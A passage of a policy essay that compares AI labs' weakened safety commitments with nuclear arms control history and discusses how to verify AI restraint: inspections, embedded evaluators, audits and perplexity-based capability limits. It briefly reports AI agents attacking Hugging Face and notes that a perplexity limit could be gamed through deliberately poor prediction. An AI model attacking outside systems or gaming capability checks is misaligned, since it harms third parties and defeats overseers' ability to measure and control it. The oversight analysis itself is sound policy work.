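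If distrust can spread among developers, restraint might too. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Mowshowitz suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new models at its most capable levels, Opus and Mythos, until the end of the year, unless OpenAI or another developer caught up. He thought Anthropic could wait because it was ahead. OpenAI released a successor in November, which would have ended the pause after about two months.

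The companies have also continued to work together despite the rollbacks. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a common body for safety standards by early 2027. On 30 November, a few hours after Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company gives up much less by making a proposal than by delaying, and OpenAI's leaders may have chosen the timing more for publicity than out of trust.

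A company that distrusts its rivals can also ask for a law that binds everyone, as Amodei now does, a response that the original argument leaves out. If governments agree, a broken promise could lead to stricter safeguards than the promise provided, though developers would have more months or years to race before the law took effect.

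## What happened when nuclear restraints were loosened

AI companies have been revising their safety promises for only about three years, which is too short a time to show how their rivals will eventually respond. The nuclear powers have been adopting and dropping restraints since 1958. If loosening a restraint destroys trust and restarts competition, the rival should soon do more of whatever the restraint had limited, and should do it because of the rollback. We can tell from the dates whether the rival did more. It is harder to establish why, because governments usually have several reasons and publicly give the one that makes them look best.

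### The test moratorium of 1958–61

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, and people around the world grew afraid of the fallout. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, that this put Washington under great pressure. President Eisenhower had worried for years that other countries saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In August he offered to stop testing for a year, starting when talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed its tests.

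All three countries hurried through more tests before the deadline. According to Time's *The Atom Tumult Fallout*, Moscow radio announced that the West had "forced" the Soviet Union to resume, and some Western observers concluded that it had never meant its own halt to last. Soviet tests continued for several days after the talks opened. The president said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would refrain from testing for the time being. The Soviet tests stopped. The moratorium rested on separate public statements rather than a signed agreement, and it had survived a breach in its first week.

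In August 1959 the United States extended its halt on nuclear tests to the end of the year. The Soviet government replied that it would not test again until another country did. Time observed that this left the Americans to take the blame if they went first. Pressure to resume testing was growing. New data suggested, wrongly as it turned out, that small underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than scientists had thought. The halt had also delayed a smaller warhead for the Minuteman missile. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that the administration planned to move quietly towards new tests in 1960.

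In a mild and very public rollback, Eisenhower let the formal US commitment not to test nuclear weapons lapse on 29 December 1959. He announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and that laboratory experiments would continue. These experiments came to include a few dozen secret ones at Los Alamos with minute nuclear yields.

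The Soviet Union did not respond by testing, and the talks made progress. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had left only two large questions for a summit in Paris: how many inspections to allow and how long to halt small underground tests. Then on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

France had joined neither the talks nor the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet negotiators complained that France, an American ally, was testing for the benefit of the whole Western side.

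On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, and the first took place in mid-September. In October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever, at around 50 megatons. American atmospheric tests did not begin until April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

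### Whether Eisenhower's statement caused the collapse

The Soviet tests came 20 months after Eisenhower's statement, and the United States announced no resumption in that time. The French tests are a slightly better explanation because they arguably met the condition in the Soviet promise, but the first of them took place 18 months before the Soviet tests, too early to account for the timing.

Khrushchev had his own reasons to resume testing. His military wanted to test, and the United States had carried out more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union before the halt. He was also in a crisis over West Berlin, and the Berlin Wall had gone up that August. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told weapons scientists in July that tests would resume in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note objecting, and Khrushchev rebuked him in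 front of the other guests at dinner.

The preparations must have started before July, and it matters how long before. Time reported in 1958 that the United States needed 18 months to prepare a full-scale test series. If Soviet engineers took that long, they began in early 1960, just after Eisenhower's statement and the first French bomb. But in 1961–62 the Americans prepared a series in under eight months. At that speed, Soviet engineers could have begun in January 1961, a year after the statement and well after the U-2 affair.

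The statement probably made the moratorium easier to break. A government that resumed testing in 1961 was no longer breaking a fixed mutual pledge, and Soviet planners knew that the Americans were keeping themselves ready to resume. The day after Eisenhower spoke, the Atomic Energy Commission (1959), which ran the American tests, was drafting an answer to inquiries about how soon it could start again. But most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union resumed testing for its own reasons.

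The Soviet resumption had a clearer effect on trust. When Kennedy announced the American atmospheric tests in March 1962, he said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium", but he kept negotiating. The two sides could not agree on the number of inspections. American negotiators came down from 20 a year to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to accept 5 or 6, but Khrushchev offered 2 or 3 at most. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Cuban missile crisis made both leaders more eager for a deal, and on 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

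The two rivals reached a binding agreement less than two years after one of them had broken its word with a day's notice. They did not have to rebuild trust first, because each could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory. They also gave up less than they appeared to. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on conditions that included continued testing, and underground tests became routine.

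### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences because a country facing a strong defence would be expected to build more missiles to get through it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He argued that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states" such as North Korea, which had no part in the old balance with Moscow.

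President Putin called the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake, but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. This was a small retaliation, because START II had never come into force. A few weeks earlier, Putin and President Bush had signed a new treaty to cut each country's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Both arsenals kept shrinking, and New START set lower limits in 2010.

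In March 2018, Putin unveiled several new weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal, which could reasonably have been called harmless in 2010. Critics of Bush's decision accept Putin's explanation. Defenders point out that the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack, and that the gliding warhead grew out of a Soviet project of the 1980s.

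The project predates the withdrawal, but the loss of a legal limit on American defences may have given Russia a reason to finish it. Russian planners had to consider how many interceptors there might be in 20 years, and after 2002 no treaty capped the number. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) still listed American missile defence among Russia's reasons for having suspended New START. But a government that wanted new weapons anyway would also find this complaint useful, so it is weak evidence of Russia's motives.

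### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and in February 2019 the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It blamed the Russian missile, and American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build such weapons without limit.

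Russia denied the charge and displayed the missile's container and launcher. American officials replied that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at it. Russia in turn alleged that American launchers for defensive missiles in Romania could also fire cruise missiles.

Competition did resume after this treaty ended. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. Putin offered not to deploy such missiles in any region where the Americans had none. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the disputed missile. In 2024 the American army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia dropped its offer in August 2025.

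Each side dates the rollback differently. If the American account is right, Russia had secretly begun competing years before the withdrawal, and the treaty's formal end only allowed the United States to join in. Most of NATO accepted that account. Supporters of the account still disagree about whether the American withdrawal was wise, because it freed Russia to deploy openly and spared it from answering for a violation. The timing suggests that neither government was taken by surprise, since designing and testing a missile takes longer than 16 days.

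### New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the long-range weapons ready for use. In February 2023, well before the treaty expired, Russia suspended its participation, and that March it stopped sharing data about its nuclear forces, as Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*. This rolled back verification, but both countries promised to stay within the numerical limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that American officials thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, but had "high confidence" that it had not exceeded it on a large scale.

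In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that Russia was "grossly" violating it and that he wanted a new and better one. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes two further American objections. The treaty did not cover China or Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. China replied that countries with far larger arsenals should make cuts first.

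The Russian Foreign Ministry announced that neither side was bound by anything any longer. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Antiwar.com's *State Department Official* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, denied that there was even a "gentlemen's agreement" to observe them.

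Each government blames the other for the loss of New START, and their critics disagree about who is at fault. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, argues that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so accepting Putin's offer would have bound only the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* acknowledges that Russia had used the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine, but stresses that Russia kept to the limits and that Washington did not answer its offer. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, argues that the mistake was making a deal with Russia depend on China, which Trump had tried without success in 2020.

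Either country could expand its deployed forces quickly. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, more than the roughly 1,770 it deploys, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). Knox calculated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) that the two countries could add hundreds of weapons to their missiles and bombers within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

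There is little public sign that they have done so. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) put Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, slightly more than the year before, and found that the large increase in tactical weapons that the Pentagon had predicted had not happened. But that estimate dates from May, three months after the treaty ended, and nobody has inspected either arsenal since 2020. In October, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argued for putting more warheads on American missiles.

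Diplomacy has fared worse than the numbers. In October Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no basis for resuming talks with Washington on nuclear stability, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Ryabkov did say in June that the older hotlines and agreements on missile launches still worked, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

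The present situation is much like that of early 1960. Russia is holding back on condition that the United States does too, the United States considers itself free to act, and no binding limit is in force. The 1960 arrangement lasted 20 months, and only ten have passed since New START expired.

### The cuts of 1991

Governments have also made large cuts without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, remove tactical weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then the leader of Russia, confirmed and extended them. Each side withdrew thousands of weapons from service without negotiations or inspections.

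Bush acted because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, and American officials feared, as Gorbachev did, that somebody might lose or steal Soviet weapons as the country broke up. Many of the American weapons were also of little use by then, since the shorter-range ones in West Germany could hardly have hit targets outside Germany. The cuts therefore didn't require much trust. In terms of the belief calculation for AI developers, each side gained enough from its own cuts that it would have lost little if the other had cheated.

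Both sides wanted the 1991 cut in tactical weapons, but without inspections they still could not settle a disagreement about the numbers 35 years later. American officials have accused Russia of never completing its share, and nobody outside Russia knows exactly how many tactical weapons it kept. New START did not cover these weapons, and in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary for arms control, called Russia's advantage in them "intolerable".

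### Three decades almost without tests

Gorbachev had already halted nuclear tests on his own in August 1985, but the Reagan administration kept testing and he ended the halt in early 1987. He tried again in October 1991, with more success. France suspended its tests in 1992. That year Congress also imposed a nine-month halt on a reluctant President Bush by attaching it to a spending bill that paid for a huge physics project in Texas. Bill Clinton kept extending it, even after China tested in 1993. More than 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past 30 years, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

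France's resumption of nuclear testing in 1995 is the best counterexample to the idea that rollbacks spread. In June of that year, President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of up to eight tests, starting in September. He said France needed the data to rely on computer simulation afterwards. Protesters boycotted French wine, and there were riots in Tahiti. Neither the United States nor Russia resumed testing. France stopped after six tests, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and dismantled its test site.

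That treaty has never come into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant explained. No country responded to either decision with a nuclear test.

The most serious challenge to the testing moratorium began on 30 October 2025, when Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. It was unclear what he meant by the order. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that he gave it to a department that does not test warheads, and that his officials' explanations did not clarify it. Experts told Losey (2025), for *Experts*, that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and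 use the opportunity to catch up. As of September 2026, UN officials were still warning that testing might resume. The United States had meanwhile set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests, which it suspects China of conducting, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

### What decided the outcome, and whether AI has an equivalent

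Rivals responded fastest when they had their own reasons to do what the restraint forbade. In 1961 the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear testing and had much to learn from more tests. The United States has carried out more tests than any other country and can maintain its warheads with simulations, so if every country resumed testing, it would gain little and its rivals would gain a lot. Among AI developers, the one that is behind has the most to gain from ending a joint pause. The leader would give up its advantage by ending the pause, unless it expected to be overtaken.

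Long notice gave rivals time to react calmly, but this only helped if they used it. During the six months' notice Bush gave before leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, the two sides finished a new treaty. They had another six months before the INF Treaty ended in 2019, and years of warning before New START expired, but agreed on no new treaty either time. In 1961, Kennedy was angry that the Soviet Union had prepared its tests in secret, which gave it a lead of almost eight months in atmospheric testing. An AI company can also prepare in secret, by training a model it has not announced. No AI rule requires six months' warning before a safeguard is weakened. California's law requires a developer to publish a major change to its safety framework, with its reasons, within 30 days after making it. Six months' notice would be a lot to ask of companies whose lead may be no longer than that.

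Chirac's explanation worked because people could check it against what France did. He named a purpose and a maximum number of tests, and then he stopped. When governments blamed a rival's hidden cheating, as both sides did over the INF Treaty, outsiders could not check the claim and the rival could make the same accusation. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause, that competitors would go ahead anyway, is closer to the second kind of explanation. A developer that loosened a safeguard for one named model, for a stated period, and then restored it would follow the French example. No frontier developer is publicly known to have done this.

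Verification made the greatest difference to whether rivals could repair the damage. They replaced the broken 1958 test moratorium within two years by banning tests they could detect from a distance, but they still argue over tactical weapons and muffled tests, which are hidden from such monitoring. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI (2024), concludes that monitoring built trust between the superpowers and could do the same for AI. An AI product launch is as visible as an atmospheric nuclear test, but training and internal use are more like underground tests. The nuclear powers' main shared principle on AI is that a human must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026) points out that this principle has no agreed definitions and nobody to enforce it. The 1958 moratorium had the same weakness.

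Domestic politics created pressure both for and against nuclear testing. Generals and weapons laboratories pressed Eisenhower, Kennedy and Khrushchev to test, and the Joint Chiefs made continued underground testing a condition of their support for the 1963 test ban treaty. But Congress stopped American tests in 1992 against the president's wishes. Inside an AI company, investors and product teams can act like the generals, and employees who sign open letters can act like the protesters. No company has a body like Congress that can overrule its chief executive on safety and make the decision last.

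## How inspection and shared information can stand in for trust

The United States and the Soviet Union signed most of their arms treaties while each suspected that the other would cheat if it could. They relied on having a good chance of catching a cheat. This can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust makes no difference. Suppose mutual restraint is again worth 3 to each developer, mutual loosening 1, and loosening alone 4. Suppose also that the rival has a probability d of noticing in time to loosen too, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 4 to 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, on average, so keeping the safeguard is worth at least as much once d reaches 1/3. The more a developer could gain by loosening alone, the better inspection has to be. If loosening alone were worth 10, the rival would have to catch the cheat at least seven times out of nine.

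The calculation depends on the rival noticing a violation in time. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, argued that verification was good enough if it would reveal any militarily important violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Inspectors could miss small violations and still meet this standard.

### What satellites, inspectors and hotlines could reveal

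In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory from orbit, and such pictures helped analysts correct the missile-gap forecasts within about a year. The 1972 treaties legally protected this spying, with each side promising not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its weapons from them. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs but not the warheads on each missile, so SALT I limited launchers rather than warheads. Both countries then put several warheads on individual missiles, and their warhead totals kept rising.

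Satellites were best at detecting large, slow projects. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which never went into operation.

Inspectors could see what satellites missed. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

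Inspectors are much less useful at places they haven't been told about. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha to check the material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War, the agency discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme, part of which had been running at the same centre.

Exchanging data made inspections more powerful. Under New START, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year and reported many of their movements in between. The list alone proved nothing, since a country could lie, but it made even a single missile in the wrong place evidence of cheating.

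A hotline lets a government explain something alarming before the other side reacts, though it cannot detect anything itself. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after a crisis in which messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft in the area were going to help a damaged American ship. Such messages help only if they reach the right people. In 1995 Norway warned Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the warning did not reach the Russian radar crews, and their alert went up to President Yeltsin.

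### What outsiders can count in AI

A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a field of missile silos. It needs land, electricity and cooling, and only a few companies make advanced chips and their memory. Satellite images help assess single sites such as Horinger, but totals for a whole country are much less certain.

More seriously, a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Satellite images would not show whether a lab is racing or using nearly all its chips to serve customers. Inspectors would also need fairly exact figures, because a modest cut in the share of chips used for research slows a lab only a little. Gan calculates that cutting this share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 22.1, since the lab's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

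A model's weights fit on a few disks. A better training method may be a few lines of code, or an idea in a researcher's head. Developers normally don't share their records of what data a model learned from and which behaviour they rewarded.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would declare how it had trained its models, and inspectors would check, for a sample of chips, that the declared training produces weights with the saved fingerprints. This resembles the New START warhead count, in which inspectors compare a sample with a declaration. Shavit's method could catch a large secret training run on chips the inspectors know about, but it would not reveal a new algorithm that a developer had not yet used or a safety test that it had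 skipped.

Companies can also publish data about themselves, as Anthropic did in September 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development and contributes to more than 90 percent. Automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by the company's internal agents. Anthropic calculated that 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work.

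If Anthropic published this last figure every month, a fall from 6 to 3 percent would be a fairly clear sign of a rollback. So far the figure covers only one week in July, and Anthropic measured it itself. A developer could also keep the percentage steady by relabelling other projects as safety research, so rivals would also need to agree on what counts as safety research.

Sharing the research itself would go further. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its findings about capability at once. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models, so each lab would bear all the danger its research added. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some findings secret, and what they publish also reaches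 foreign rivals. A single hidden breakthrough would give one lab a lead again, so even this arrangement would need inspectors.

### Outside evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order, but he regards the evaluators as the key to checking any promise to slow down. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express quotes him as writing that they could establish "at the level of nuts and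 bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

Anthropic took the first step alone in October, when it gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may tell the public what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers see little and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

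Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short pilots, and the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages or talk to whomever they like. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, but it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the one it proposed.

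The main purpose of Amodei's proposal was to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and none of the four has that job. An evaluator can find a dangerous tendency in a model without learning that the company has halved its testing time.

Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the dismissals may hesitate before answering an evaluator's question.

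### What METR found at Anthropic

A separate METR investigation, begun before Amodei's plan, shows what outsiders can learn from deep access. METR examined internal test scores and interviewed researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. Without the investigation, outsiders would have had to rely on Anthropic's own opinion about whether it had crossed that threshold.

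But Anthropic removed much from the published report, including some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

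Nuclear inspectors needed to know only how many warheads there were, so the warheads could be covered to protect secrets. With AI, the evidence an inspector needs is often the secret itself. For example, judging whether progress will speed up further requires knowing what is driving it, which a competitor would also like to know. An evaluator can read the evidence and publish only a conclusion, but then rivals have to trust the evaluator.

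### An accord with auditors but no speed limit

On 29 September Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.) The accord has four layers of controls, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

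*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord contains no penalties. It also names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard points out, and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. The signatories did write that it might make sense to turn the measures into law eventually.

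Under the accord, auditors' reports go to the company's board and need not be published. If a company weakened a control, its directors would hear first, and its rivals might never find out. The reports could still make companies more careful, since a director who has read a bad one cannot claim ignorance. Gan accepts that audits may reduce risk in this way but finds that they would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much from finishing sooner. New START used inspections to check compliance with a limit, but the accord sets no limit on speed for its inspections to check.

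### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days before the accord. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Their announcements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, though Beijing kept the term "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

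The announcements do not define an incident or require either country to report one, but the channel could still be useful. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, Beijing might have suspected the American government, and Chinese officials could have used the channel to ask. But they would have had to wait for an answer, because OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that the agents were its own.

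Neither government has supported a slowdown. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, which doesn't commit anyone to a slower pace. Many Americans may disagree with Trump's position. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly.

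The Chinese reaction to Amodei's plan was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Beijing's response included the phrase "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times saw the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Part of this may be propaganda, but Amodei's proposal combines talks with tighter controls on the chips China can buy. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans want both countries to slow down while the United States stays ahead.

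In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly for that reason. Salib wants the United States to be prepared to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's AI progress. The threat could work if Beijing believes that a deal would prevent the throttling. If Beijing sees throttling as the real aim, the threat will confirm its suspicions and may lead it to race harder.

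### Limits on how capable a model may become

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit, under which developers would agree not to build models above a certain level of ability until they could understand and monitor them better. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this eight days later. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model.

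Inspection might solve a problem the two executives described. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and the executives said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Their preferred yardstick, alongside other tests, is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads a text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

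perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely choices. A lower perplexity is better.

Developers split text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexity scores hard to compare. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 10, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 125 tokens has a perplexity of 10^(100/125), or about 6.3. Measuring the score per character would solve this problem, but developers would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

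Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify what improvement in monitoring would allow developers to pass the first limit, or who would confirm it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki suggested one example, a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning.

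A limit based on perplexity could also push developers that reach it towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. This would be a bad side effect, given that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack. Developers could also game the limit easily, because a poor score would keep a model within it, and making a model predict badly is far easier than making it predict well.

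Perplexity has an advantage for early warning because a developer can measure it throughout pretraining, long before the model is ready for tests of hacking or biological knowledge. It might work as a trigger for bringing in evaluators, even if it is too crude to determine whether a model is safe.

### The case against leaving it to the companies

Nearly all these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies wrote many of the terms themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose large fines. Karpf thinks METR's position is closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was well paid by Enron and failed to expose the fraud there. Evaluators who earn far less than the employees they work beside may also hope to be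 hired by the company they are assessing.

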